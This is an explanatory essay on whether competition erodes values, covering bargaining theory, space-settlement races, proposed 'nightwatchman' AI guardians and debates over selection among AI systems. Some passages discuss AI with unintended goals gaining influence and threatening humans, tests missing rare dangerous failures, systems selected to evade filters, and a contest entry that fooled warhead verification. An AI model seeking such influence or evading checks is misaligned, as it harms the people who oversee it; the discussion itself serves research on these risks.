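Ostrom also studied farmers in Switzerland and Japan who had avoided overusing common land for centuries. But these were small groups who dealt with the same neighbours every year. The fishers of Alanya also lived in a country with police and courts that could act against anyone who tried to take over the fishery by force.

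Countries agreed to limit CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, even though no higher authority could force them to. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts trade in these chemicals with countries that stay outside the treaty. This restriction addresses the problem that ruined the pact on Alexander's lake, where the owner who refused to sign earned more than those who did.

The ozone case shows that sovereign states can restrain themselves without a world government. It was a fairly easy test, though, because manufacturers could replace CFCs with other chemicals at a modest cost. A treaty against value erosion might require states to give up the practices that made them rich and powerful.

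### Why rivals fail to agree

Assadi relies on the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 account of why rational states go to war. War is wasteful, so both sides should prefer a settlement that reflects how the war would probably end.

Suppose North and South both claim territory worth $100 billion. A war would cost each of them $10 billion, and both think North has a 60% chance of winning. North then expects to gain $50 billion from fighting, and South expects $30 billion. Any deal that gives North between $50 billion and $70 billion of the territory is better for both than war.

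Now suppose they have different information. North thinks its chance of winning is 80%, while South thinks its own chance is 60%. North won't accept less than $70 billion and South won't accept less than $50 billion, so no division of $100 billion can satisfy both.

They could correct this by sharing what they know, but that might help the enemy. For example, Assadi says the United States would find it hard to prove that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike without making them more vulnerable to one. He suggests that cryptography might help, for instance through zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Reliable lie detectors could also let leaders prove how determined they were, but current ones don't seem to work well.

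Even if North and South agreed about the odds, they might not be able to trust each other's promises. Once North had 60% of the territory, it would be stronger and could demand more, so South might prefer to fight immediately, while it still had a 40% chance of winning.

One remedy is to make countries pay a deposit that they lose if they break the agreement, as Jon Hovi and his collaborators have proposed for environmental treaties. On Alexander's lake, an owner who secretly turned off his filter would gain $299 a month, or $3,588 if the others took a year to catch him. A deposit of $4,000 would make that unprofitable. Somebody would have to keep the deposits where no member could seize them, and the scheme would not restrain owners who refused to join. Assadi thinks cryptographic escrow might eventually hold such deposits without a trusted bank, though at present its main users are criminals.

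### Machines that enforce treaties

Bostrom and Carl Shulman have suggested "treaty bots", robots that rivals would build together to enforce their agreements. Each side would need to be sure the other had not sabotaged the design, and Assadi describes a contest that shows how hard this could be.

Entrants in the Underhanded C Contest write computer programs that look harmless to experts but contain malicious code. In 2015, the organisers worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative on a scenario in which two countries have agreed to dismantle warheads under inspection. A computer compares measurements of each object with those of a real warhead and reports only whether they match, so that no secrets leak. The entrants had to write software that would pass review but accept fake warheads.

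The winning program changed how many bytes of data the computer analysed, so that an object with very little fissile material could pass as a warhead. A country using it could get credit for destroying fakes while keeping real weapons. The researcher Lennart Heim points out that the trick might have failed in a programming language that allows formal verification, a mathematical proof of how a program will behave. But the two sides could still misunderstand what they had written together, and one could exploit that.

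Some futurists expect very advanced AI systems to have much less trouble with agreements, because they could show each other their code and modify themselves to keep promises. Assadi isn't convinced, because systems built from neural networks might not understand even their own code. He also thinks it is too early to be very confident that technology will favour transparency over deception.

### Whether wealth would make people easier to satisfy

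Growing prosperity might help people reach agreements. Ben Garfinkel, whom Assadi quotes, argues that richer neighbours are more tempting to rob, but richer people also care less about each extra dollar. He thinks people become satisfied quickly enough for conflict to lose its appeal.

Suppose each doubling of wealth adds one unit to a person's well-being, and that both bare subsistence and death count as zero. A fight offers a 90% chance of doubling the person's wealth and a 10% chance of death. Someone with eight times subsistence income has three units of well-being. Fighting gives them an expected 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 units, so they fight. Someone with 1,024 times subsistence has ten units, and fighting gives them an expected 0.9 × 11 = 9.9, so they settle. The two options are equally good at 512 times subsistence.

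Assadi notes that this depends on facts about modern human psychology that may change. An agent that wanted resources to make as many copies of itself as possible might value the thousandth star as much as the first. It would take the same gamble at any level of wealth, because a 90% chance of doubling its resources is worth 1.8 times what it has now. This seriously weakens the argument from prosperity, since writers who worry about value erosion expect competition to favour such agents.

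People's moral and political goals might also converge. Assadi says many disagreements may really be about facts, which better research could settle. People might discover objective moral truths, or reach similar values through careful reflection. He thinks each is possible but doesn't rely on any of them.

### Communities that nobody can conquer

A strong enough defence would make agreement unnecessary. Assadi's example is the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean. For a long time, farmers had no ships that could reach the most remote islands, so the islanders could keep their way of life no matter how badly they would have done in a war with farmers. This protection ended when navigation improved, although some Andamanese still live by hunting and gathering.

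A defence also has to keep up with growing rivals. In the earlier tax example, the country that protects music and leisure falls behind its rival by another factor of ten every 240 years. If this continued, the rival would eventually overcome any fixed defensive advantage. But growth must slow as both sides approach physical limits, and a large enough advantage could then last.

The physics of space might favour defence. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies so far that nothing from one can affect another. Assadi thinks it is unclear whether technology will favour defence before then. Competing groups might also have to give up a lot of present consumption to secure territory for the distant future, and they may not be willing to.

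Strong defences would still leave a race for everything unclaimed. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes this point and adds other dangers. A well-defended colony could create enormous suffering on its own territory. It might also destroy its neighbours without invading them, if physics allows something like vacuum decay, a hypothetical process that would destroy all matter in a bubble expanding at the speed of light. If a billion star systems each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing something like this, about a thousand would do it.

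### Whether settling space would lead to war

The philosopher Émile Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, argued in *Space colonization and suffering risks* (2018) that space settlement would probably lead to catastrophic wars. People on different worlds would grow apart in their biology, culture and politics, and would have weapons that could devastate planets. No central government could keep order over such distances. Deterrence would be unreliable, so colonies that feared an attack might strike first. Torres concluded that humanity should put off colonising space for as long as possible.

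In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney points out that the rockets that took people to space grew out of the same technology as nuclear missiles, and that a machine that could push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. He expects colonies elsewhere in the solar system to become new rivals, and he would postpone settlement while strengthening arms control and cooperation on Earth.

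The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied to Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019). He agreed that people should consider the risk of vast suffering when planning for space, but was not persuaded by Torres's picture of a war of all against all. He worried more that people would take such arguments too seriously and delay or prevent human flourishing in space.

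Much of this dispute depends on whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage. Distance slows an invading fleet as well as a police force, and defenders could use the resources of a whole star system while the fleet travelled. This is a good reason to doubt that colonies would constantly conquer one another. These advantages would help less against attackers who only want to destroy, since a fast projectile needs no supplies or reinforcements. Torres's point about government is stronger. If nobody can enforce order after the colonists leave, they have to bring the rules and some means of enforcing them.

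### Dividing space before anyone gets there

Hanson's race depends on nobody being able to enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so allocating secure shares in advance would remove the reason to hurry. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* suggests that settling some questions early, including whether to allocate property in advance, could be an especially promising way to avoid the worst outcomes in space.

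There may be less time to do this than the distances suggest. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company with a temporary technological lead could extend that lead by grabbing unowned resources in the solar system. This could give it a Dyson swarm, a vast collection of structures that capture a star's energy. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that no amount of economic power on Earth could compete with the owner of one.

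Existing law doesn't divide up space. According to Cassandra Steer's *Why current space race could turn fatal*, the 1967 Outer Space Treaty calls space the province of all humankind, forbids appropriation and claims of sovereignty, and prohibits weapons of mass destruction. Steer thinks of the treaty as a constitution that still needs more detailed rules beneath it.

A ban on owning territory can fail to stop the race for resources. If a company can't own an asteroid but can own any metal it removes, it has a reason to remove as much as possible before others arrive, just as fishing boats compete for fish that belong to nobody until someone catches them. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* describes a dispute about whether the treaty allows companies to own what they remove, and whether its ban covers private owners as well as states. The Guardian (2025) reports that the United States, Luxembourg,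 the United Arab Emirates and Japan have licensing systems for space resources, while Russia and China defend space as common property.

The current rules for space are not keeping up either. Barentine and Venkatesan (2026), in *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves*, call the treaty "deeply aspirational" but weak. Sandler (2025), in *Governing Outer Space*, finds that human activity in space is outpacing the rules and that international cooperation has withered since the original space race.

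The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in 2026, describes much more ambitious rules. The project presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race to superintelligence, which humanity delays building until 2040. In the epilogue, everyone receives a sellable share of the reachable universe. Readers on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, put each share at about one ten-billionth. The accompanying space governance supplement also considers releasing the resources in stages, with a tenth at once, another tenth after a century and another after a millennium.

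### A guardian on every ship

To enforce these property rights, the supplement suggests that every probe sent to another star carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI that would stop the colony from seizing other people's resources. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that does little more than protect people and their property.

In Forethought's account of how this might work, the nightwatchman would stay powerful enough to overrule anyone in its star system. It would let a new probe leave only if the probe carried another nightwatchman and obeyed rules against wasteful racing. It would also prevent attempts to destroy the universe or create astronomical suffering, but would otherwise let the inhabitants govern themselves. It could enforce contracts between galaxies, even though news of a broken promise might take two million years to arrive.

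Bostrom would probably call this a singleton. Guardians that enforce one code everywhere, and that nobody can challenge, fit his definition even if they have no capital and very few laws. The parties could agree on what the code says and who may change it, but enforcing it would still require something very like the single authority this approach was meant to avoid.

Forethought acknowledges that a bad code could become permanent and that the guardians would need extensive surveillance. A shared flaw could also disable them all. If a single design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, there is a 1% chance that every guardian has it. Ten independent designs, each with the same 1% chance, would almost never all fail, but the chance that at least one is flawed would be nearly 10%. The ten designs are therefore more dangerous if one rogue colony can destroy everything.

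Forethought would probably oppose the scheme without a guarantee that the guardians would enforce only the narrow code. It also suggests the guardians could switch themselves off once colonists had settled every reachable star, and ideally once the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another.

### Permanent owners and permanent inequality

A division that ends the race could also make inequality permanent. In the epilogue to *AI 2040*, people can sell their shares for wealth on Earth, so those who are rich when superintelligence arrives could own far more of the universe than everyone else. Critics object that this would create a permanent underclass, even if its members were very rich by today's standards.

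The objection is stronger if resources can make a life longer as well as more luxurious. A second mansion adds little to a life, but a digital mind with a thousand galaxies could run for roughly a thousand times as long as one with a single galaxy. The prospect of a final division might also start a race on Earth, with people taking risks to get rich before it happened.

One remedy is to forbid people to sell their shares. Russia's privatisation in the 1990s shows the danger of allowing sales, since many citizens sold their vouchers cheaply and a few people gained control of much of the economy. But a ban would also block trades that benefit both sides. One reader of *AI 2040* doubted that mass sales would happen even without a ban, because there might not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority of owners.

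Another remedy is to leave most of space unallocated. Doubling the radius of a sphere multiplies its volume by eight, so a first division that reached halfway to the limit of reachable space would allocate only an eighth of the total. Later generations could correct its mistakes. But if each new round gave an equal share to every living mind, people could copy themselves to claim more. To prevent this, the organisers could count all copies of one person as a single claimant, much as a government could split one guaranteed income among the copies.

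Equal shares wouldn't guarantee that people use them well either. Some readers worried about giving large parts of the universe to religious or political fanatics, who might use AI to keep their descendants faithful forever. The scenario has rules against slavery and torture, but one reader thought a rule against brainwashing would be harder to define. Another replied that the most obvious alternative was an all-out struggle over whose beliefs would control the future, and that agreements to live and let live had worked better than most others so far.

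All these plans also assume that property rights will still exist. *on owning galaxies* attributes that assumption to a lack of imagination about what superintelligence would change. A legal claim to a galaxy is worth something only if the most powerful AI systems respect it, so the division would also need a way to ensure that they did.

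## The case that selection favours strategies and leaves values alone

Treaties, strong defences and a single protective authority are all meant to solve the problem that agents who care only about growth will outgrow everyone else. Carl Shulman and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubt that this problem is as serious as it looks. Assadi traces their argument to a blog post that Shulman wrote in 2012 and Christiano elaborated the next year. They argue that anyone who cares about the distant future has a reason to gather resources now, whatever they plan to do with them later. A miser and a philanthropist who means to give everything away at ninety may invest in the same way until then. Selection could therefore spread the best strategy for gaining resources without favouring either person's values.

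### Eudaimonians and Locusts

Shulman imagines two neighbouring civilisations that begin colonising an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to spread as fast as they can, and their colonies contain little happiness and may even be miserable. In Hanson's model of a space race, colonists who slowed down to make people happy would fall behind those who didn't.

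Shulman replies that the Eudaimonians can race at almost full speed until they reach the most distant galaxies available, and only then start creating happy lives. Their one handicap is that each probe has to carry instructions to do this eventually.

He expects the handicap to be tiny. A probe that can build more probes at every stop needs an AI, star maps and a store of engineering knowledge, perhaps many exabytes of data. An exabyte is a billion gigabytes, so a gigabyte of extra instructions would add less than a billionth to the data. Engines, fuel, shielding and factories would weigh far more than the data storage. If they weighed a thousand times as much, and speed fell in proportion to weight, the instructions would slow the probe by about one part in a trillion.

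Over 10 billion light years, that penalty comes to 10^10 × 10^−12 = 0.01 light years. At close to the speed of light, the Eudaimonians would arrive about four days late after a 10-billion-year journey. Shulman thinks random events, such as collisions with meteorites or unusually wide gaps between stars, would matter far more.

### Why a finite universe matters

Even a tiny penalty would be ruinous if the race could go on forever. Suppose the two home worlds are 10 light years apart and luck plays no part. The Eudaimonians start 10 light years closer to the stars on their own side. The Locusts slowly close the gap, overtake them and eventually surround them. The region the Eudaimonians reach first is a ball whose width is roughly 10 light years divided by the speed penalty.

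With a penalty of one part in a trillion, the ball is 10 trillion light years wide. But the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away too fast for any probe to catch, so colonists can reach only those within some billions of light years, and the race ends long before the Locusts can surround anyone.

The table gives the results for a reachable region with a radius of 10 billion light years, ignoring the expansion of space during the journey.

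| Speed penalty | Distance behind after 10 billion light years | Width of the ball | Eudaimonians' share of the region |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One in a trillion | 0.01 light years | 10 trillion light years | Just under half |
| One in a billion | 10 light years | 10 billion light years | 12.5% |
| One in a million | 10,000 light years | 10 million light years | About one part in 8 billion |

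The argument therefore depends heavily on how small the penalty is. A penalty of one part in a million also sounds negligible, but the Eudaimonians would lose nearly everything to it unless they were lucky. They could do well if accidents often delayed colonists by much more than 10,000 years, which is plausible over such a long journey but far from certain.

Shulman points out that an even split without waste could be half as good as a universe the Eudaimonians had to themselves. Bostrom fears a much worse outcome, in which eudaemonic agents' share of the world's resources shrinks towards zero.

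The Eudaimonians would at first burn resources for speed, as the Locusts would, because each extra galaxy could later hold more happy people. But as empty galaxies ran out, extra speed would gain them less, and they would have no reason to burn the resources of the last places they settled. Those places make up much of the total, since about half of a sphere's volume lies in the outermost fifth of its radius.

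### Foresight and self-control

Hanson accepted much of this in a comment on Shulman's post. He agreed that a group controlling a large part of the initial front could end up with a large part of whatever the race left unburned. It would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else, and use an oasis for its own purposes only once that oasis was too far behind the front to affect the race. Hanson added that this would take great foresight and self-control.

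He has reasons to think people lack both. *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, a post on his blog, cites the physicist Freeman Dyson, whose experience was that big, slow projects consistently lose to fast experiments. It also mentions families that grow rich and are poor again within three generations, because the grandchildren don't inherit the habits that made the money. Religions and ideologies are a partial exception, since they work hard to teach the young and keep their converts.

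A reply to Hanson's comment observed that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human. This is a good answer for the journey itself, but people would still need some foresight before the launch, because somebody must pay for instructions that will benefit strangers billions of years later. Another commenter doubted that anyone would bother. However, launching the first probes would take an enormous effort, and few people would get excited about machines that only multiplied.

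### Why evolution has looked selfish so far

Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, extends the argument from space to evolution in general. He expects the future to be much more altruistic than the present, and thinks it is essentially a mistake to picture it sliding into cutthroat competition without empathy. If one person wants to fill the universe with happy people and a rival wants to fill it with copies of himself, the altruist will first gather resources too, or join with others to stop the rival, and leave making people happy until later.

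Christiano gives two reasons why history doesn't look like this. Animals don't plan backwards from a distant goal, so the ones that multiply are those with immediate drives to eat, fight and mate. Similarly, he thinks organisations that value expansion for its own sake expand aggressively, while others find it hard to expand as a means to something else without compromising their values.

The other reason is that parents pass on their values very inaccurately. Children form their own values, and a foundation can grow only by hiring staff, so its values gradually drift back towards those of the people available to hire. A value that doesn't survive from one generation to the next can't spread, however well it serves those who hold it. Christiano thinks machine intelligence could remove both obstacles, because machines could plan far ahead and pass their exact values on to their successors.

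Selection would then favour patience. Suppose two investors start with equal wealth and both earn 5% a year, but one spends 3% of her wealth each year and the other 1%. The patient investor will have about seven times as much after a century and more than 16,000 times as much after five centuries. Christiano expects the same to happen in politics and in family size, so that people who care about the distant future eventually have nearly all the influence over it.

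This is a large exception to the idea that selection leaves values alone, because most people act most of the time on the values that lose, which concern what happens to themselves in the near future. The exception is also compatible with much of what Bostrom predicts, since an agent who insisted on music and parties today would still fall behind. But Bostrom fears that the winners would be agents with no interest in anything worthwhile, while Christiano expects them to be people who were saving their resources for something they value.

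He is optimistic about what they would be saving for. People tend to be more generous when they think about the far future than when they plan their own week, and most want their descendants to be able to reconsider hasty ideas. If people with different long-term aims bargained successfully, he would expect the result to be perhaps ten times worse than his own ideal, but probably not a thousand times worse. He also thinks altruists could produce most of the value in the world with 1% of its resources, because self-interested people have little reason to create large, happy populations.

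*Should we expect the future to be good*, a paper hosted by the Center on Long-Term Risk, breaks Christiano's argument into three premises and challenges all of them. It calls the people who would gain influence "longtermists" instead of altruists, because the claim that altruists will win is much less plausible. Patience can serve any long-term aim, so a tyrant who wanted statues of himself in every galaxy could be as patient as anyone. The paper also questions whether people with good values would make the future good even if they had most of the influence, and concludes that we should be deeply uncertain.

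Tomasik (2013) is also doubtful in *The Future of Darwinism*. He observes that competition has arisen repeatedly in physical, biological and social systems, though cooperation has often grown too, for example in multicellular organisms and human societies. He is unsure whether competition or the deliberate decisions of a unified government will shape the future, and he expects that suffering would probably continue even if large-scale competition ended. If he is right, founders who preserved their values perfectly could still cause great suffering, because they might not have cared enough to prevent it.

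### Copying a rival's strategy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano applies similar reasoning to AI systems with goals their makers didn't intend. The name comes from a game theory argument about games, such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy herself. Both players can't win, so the second player has no such strategy.

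In Christiano's version, a group of humans with similar resources could use an equivalent of any strategy such an AI could use to gain influence, and would gain about as much "flexible influence". Flexible influence is useful for many purposes, and examples include money, energy and computing power.

Suppose an AI with alien goals controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the rest. The humans could divide themselves into 99 groups, each with 1% of the resources, and every group could do what the AI does. All 100 players would then be in the same position, so each could expect to end up with 1% of the total. Humans could therefore expect to keep 99%, and might do better by working together.

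For this to work, the human groups need equally capable machines that really pursue human goals. Resources must be equally useful for every purpose, and one player's gain must be another's loss, so nobody can shrink the total. Christiano's post lists ways these conditions might fail. The most obvious is that people might learn to build powerful AI before they learn to give it the right goals. The AI would then have better planners than anyone opposing it. People are also easier to kill than software, so an AI could make threats that humans couldn't return.

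Another exception is that people may care less about the long term than the AI does. If humans in the example spent only a tenth of their resources on long-term influence, they would put in 9.9 units for every one from the AI, and the AI's share would rise from 1% to about 9%. If they spent a thousandth, its share would be about 91%. Christiano wrote that this might give the AI a one-time advantage without changing what happened afterwards. The computer scientist Wei Dai objected in the comments that even a one-time advantage could mean losing much of the universe's potential value. Christiano agreed that he was worried about people not understanding or caring about the long-term future, and added that some might hand resources to an AI with bad goals because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

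### Which values would still spread

Among agents able to plan, selection would favour those that have a use for unlimited resources, as well as patience. Someone who wants a good life in one solar system has no reason to race for a million others, and so will own a tiny part of the universe when the race ends. Shulman's Eudaimonians keep up only because they want as many happy lives as possible.

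Selection should also favour boldness about risks that colonies face separately and caution about risks they share. Suppose a gamble gives a colony an even chance of tripling or disappearing. If a million colonies each take it separately, there will be about 1.5 million afterwards. If a civilisation stakes all million colonies on one coin toss, it has a 50% chance of losing everything, and after ten such tosses its chance of still existing is less than one in a thousand. A colony that cared about its own survival would refuse the separate gamble, and would lose ground to colonies that cared only about the total number of colonies.

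*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that agents who value spreading for its own sake will colonise more than agents who dislike causing "space pollution". An agent worried about creating suffering might also delay a launch until it was sure the new colony would be safe. The post accepts that other values may make much less difference to how much agents colonise because, as Shulman argues, so many of them give agents the same reason to expand first.

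Hanson expects selection to produce much simpler values. *On Evolved Values* argues that descendants who have been through enough selection should come to value having more descendants. They might please a mob or win favours from a world government, but only as a way to have more descendants. Shulman's Eudaimonians would behave in the same way during the race, so competition wouldn't favour either group if both planned perfectly. If they made mistakes, an agent that wanted descendants for their own sake would have the simpler task, because it would never have to work out when to stop competing.

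### Threats that cautious agents can't copy

Dai's more fundamental objection applies even to agents who plan perfectly. The symmetry argument assumes a fixed total to divide, but wars can destroy resources, and some agents mind that more than others. He illustrates this with a game that at most one of two players can win.

| Outcome | Value to the cautious player | Value to the reckless player |
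| --- | --- | --- |
| The cautious player wins | 3 | 0 |
| The reckless player wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

The cautious player moves first and can press a button, pass or surrender. Pressing it gives a 60% chance of victory and a 40% chance that both lose. If the cautious player passes, the reckless player gets the same three options. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

The reckless player would press the button if he got the chance, because 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is better than the 1.5 he expects from passing. The cautious player expects this, so passing is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to her. Pressing the button herself is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2, so she surrenders and nobody takes any risk.

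She could have copied the reckless player's strategy, but it was a bad one for someone who would rather see her rival win than see everything destroyed. Moving second wouldn't help her either. If both passed, her expected payoff would be 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5, so she would pass whenever she had the chance. The reckless player would therefore press the button on the opening move, and she would have no chance of winning.

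Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks the situation is closer to a fixed total. He says that if people had learned to give AI the right goals, those who cared about the long run would mostly want resources, and one side's gain would mostly be the other's loss. He allows a few exceptions, such as vacuum decay. He also thinks rivals would find it fairly easy to negotiate an end to a wasteful space race, because few of them would have values like the Locusts'. The two also disagree about how many resources a race without an agreement would burn.

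Dai answers that negotiation is easy in his game too. The players avoid disaster, but the cautious one still loses. This seems right, and the reckless player doesn't need to be a Locust. He might want a pleasant universe but think his rival's victory would be no better than ruin, as religious and political fanatics sometimes do. His threat to press the button isn't a bluff, because pressing it really is his best move. Greenblatt's reply is a good reason to expect less waste but a weaker reason for cautious agents to expect a fair share, unless reckless agents are so rare or weak that the others can safely ignore their threats.

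### When copies are imperfect

If agents can copy their values without error, Shulman and Christiano's argument is strong within these limits. Selection would remove short-sighted and easily satisfied agents, and reckless agents might gain resources from cautious ones. Among the patient agents who remained, each one's share of resources would depend mostly on what it held when the race began. A good future would then require people with good long-term values to hold a large share at the start, but they wouldn't need to suppress everyone else.

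Copying errors would weaken this conclusion, and the effect grows with the number of generations. Suppose each new probe has a one-in-a-million chance of losing its instructions to create happy lives, and nothing restores them. Probes that jump 10 million light years at a time need 1,000 generations to cover 10 billion light years, and about 99.9% of them would arrive with their instructions intact. Probes that hop 10 light years from star to star need a billion generations, and practically none would arrive with their instructions intact. For 99.9% of them to do so, the error rate would have to be one in a trillion.

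Competition wouldn't correct the errors, because a probe with damaged instructions travels just as well as an intact one. Assadi suggests that goals which serve no purpose in competition might disappear, as feet did in whales and their relatives. Shulman's answer is digital error correction, which makes changes far rarer than mutations in living things. That works well for a stored file that the probe doesn't need to read until the end of the race.

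The argument is less reassuring about minds that learn and redesign themselves on the way, or about competition on Earth, where agents would have to act on their values every day. One commenter on Christiano's 2013 post suspected that the first machines able to keep their values stable might be too inefficient to survive against machines that couldn't. Even slightly slower growth could reduce them to a small minority over enough generations. The commenter allowed that a machine with stable values might still survive as a singleton, which would bring back the single authority the argument had seemed to make unnecessary. Christiano thought it more likely than not that people would handle the transition to machine intelligence well, but put the chance below 90%.

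## The case that strong selection needs conditions the future may not meet

Copying errors could prevent patient agents from passing on their values, but they can also limit selection, because a trait that helps its owner grow will keep spreading only if the owner's successors inherit it.

### How imperfect copying can undo selection

The Price equation, which Hendrycks applies to AI systems, gives the change in a trait's average level as the sum of a selection term, Cov(w, z)/w̄, and a copying term, E(w Δz)/w̄.

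Suppose three firms spend different shares of their revenue on staff welfare, and those that spend less leave more successors. The successors all hire managers from the same labour market, so each spends 5% of its revenue on welfare, whatever its parent firm spent.

| Firm | Spending on welfare (z) | Successors (w) | Difference between successors and parent (Δz) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0% | 3 | +5 points |
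| B | 5% | 2 | 0 |
| C | 10% | 1 | −5 points |

Average spending is 5% and the average number of successors is 2. The average of w × z is (0 + 10 + 10)/3 = 6.67, and subtracting 2 × 5 gives a covariance of −3.33. Dividing by 2 makes the selection term −1.67 points. The copying term is (15 + 0 − 5)/3 divided by 2, or +1.67 points. The two terms cancel, so average spending stays at 5%.

If successors had copied their parents exactly, the average would have fallen to 3.33% in one generation and then kept falling towards zero. If they had moved halfway back to 5%, it would have fallen to 4.17% at first and never dropped below 3.33%, even if selection stayed equally strong forever.

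What protects a trait in this way is a steady pull towards a norm, not random error. If new firms are as likely to spend more than their parent as to spend less, the copying term is about zero, and selection has more variety to act on.

### Why firms evolve so little

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses a simpler form of the equation to argue that competition for limited resources doesn't always produce evolution. He asks how much selection there would be, and notes that even in biology, a mutation that gives a 3% advantage has only about a 6% chance of spreading through the population, and needs 768 generations to do it.

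Yudkowsky lists seven conditions for selection strong enough to build complex adaptations. Things must replicate, and they must differ substantially in their characteristics and in how much they reproduce. The characteristics must stay correlated with reproduction, and descendants must inherit them accurately over long lineages. New individuals must often make up a large part of the breeding population, and all of this must continue for many rounds.

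Firms compete, go bankrupt and sometimes create spin-offs, but the spin-offs don't reliably inherit their parents' traits. Much of a firm's character comes from its senior managers, and a firm can't copy its chief executive for a spin-off. If a firm's descendants barely resemble it after four generations, the effects of selection can accumulate over only about that long. By comparison, DNA picks up about one error per 100 million bases in each generation.

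Bankruptcy still removes incompetent firms. Yudkowsky compares this to short-lived stars burning out, which leaves longer-lived ones behind but doesn't make new stars last longer. He thinks the complex features of firms come mostly from the people who design them.

Machines might copy themselves much more accurately than firms do. Yudkowsky considers molecule-sized robots that copy themselves using encrypted instructions, which a single error would turn into nonsense. Selection would then have almost no variation to act on. Some assembly faults might still pass from one robot to the next, but he expects them to make little difference to reproduction. In his example, a lucky fault cuts a robot's copying time from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999.

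At that rate, the faulty robots would need about 100 million doublings to become twice as common relative to the others. If each robot weighed a trillionth of a gram, the whole population would match the mass of the Earth after about 132 doublings, or a day and a half. Once the robots ran out of matter, selection could continue only if old ones kept breaking down and making room for new ones.

### Replacement without new adaptations

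Yudkowsky's conditions are what selection needs to build something complex, and value erosion doesn't require that. A commenter on his post imagined a robot whose descendants lack the circuit that stops them replicating. That one fault could start runaway replication without a long series of improvements. The commenter made the same point about Hanson's space race, in which a reckless type of colonist could start out very rare and eventually dominate the frontier.

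In the example of the three firms, if firms copied themselves exactly, firm A's descendants would make up 98% of the population after ten generations. Selection would then nearly stop because few firms of any other type would be left, but by that point spending on staff welfare would have almost disappeared. Bostrom's worry about uploads is similar, because selection could begin with the people alive today who would happily copy themselves.

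Accurate copying strengthens selection among existing types, even though it stops new types from appearing by accident. Yudkowsky's encrypted robots are safe from evolution mainly because they all start the same. A world with many AI developers would start with many designs, and exact copying would preserve the differences between them.

New types could also be created deliberately. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, points out that AI systems could pass on what they learn and improve themselves by design, without waiting for a useful mutation.

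Firms don't need offspring to spread a practice, because they can imitate each other. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post said that a successful idea was likely to be copied. A reader objected that few American companies had adopted statistical quality control, though W. Edwards Deming and others had promoted it to manufacturers from the 1930s to the 1980s. The commenter then softened the claim to "conceivably could be". Imitation can be much faster than reproduction, but firms may still go decades without adopting a practice that would help them.

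### AI systems as domesticated animals

Hendrycks relies on Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, which leave open who or what does the selecting. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich say they think whether AI systems become selfish depends on who or what that is. They observe that dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions. But people have controlled which dogs could breed, and have often killed aggressive ones, so many breeds are meek and obedient.

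They call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and they count existing AI systems as domesticated because people decide which ones to develop, release and discard. They expect developers to weed out systems that seem selfish or deceitful. Domestication doesn't guarantee safety, since people have also bred fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill.

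Competition between companies needn't change the result. Airlines compete for passengers, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce standards. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI will be harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has many more uses and even its engineers don't understand how it works inside. They reply that breeders managed for most of history without knowing about the molecules behind inheritance. Breeders also had unpleasant surprises, such as new potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous.

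The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels doubt that the comparison with animals is reassuring. In a paper published in April 2026, they argue that breeders selected animals for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which didn't make them harder to control, whereas developers select AI systems for intelligence, which might. Boudry answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs now far outplay any grandmaster and are no harder to control than before. But a chess program can only choose moves, so it can't use its skill to resist people, as an AI that is good at persuasion or writing software might.

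In their later *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add that people will be able to judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, so tests may miss rare disasters. Suppose a system fails dangerously once in 100,000 uses. Ten thousand tests would have a 90% chance of finding no failures. If people then used the system a billion times, they could expect about 10,000 failures.

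In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that this is probably true and carries some risk, but says all breeders faced the same problem until recently. They did, but on a smaller scale. A dog with a dangerous temperament threatens the people around it, while a flaw in a popular AI system is present in every copy.

### Traits that buyers don't mean to choose

Selection continues after a system is released. Müller and colleagues argue that even if developers choose docile systems, online platforms may select for ones that hold people's attention or evade filters, and adversaries may select for ones that attack well. Boudry replies that humans would still be doing the selecting, for human purposes. He compares the harm to that done by tobacco companies, which designed cigarettes to be as addictive as possible.

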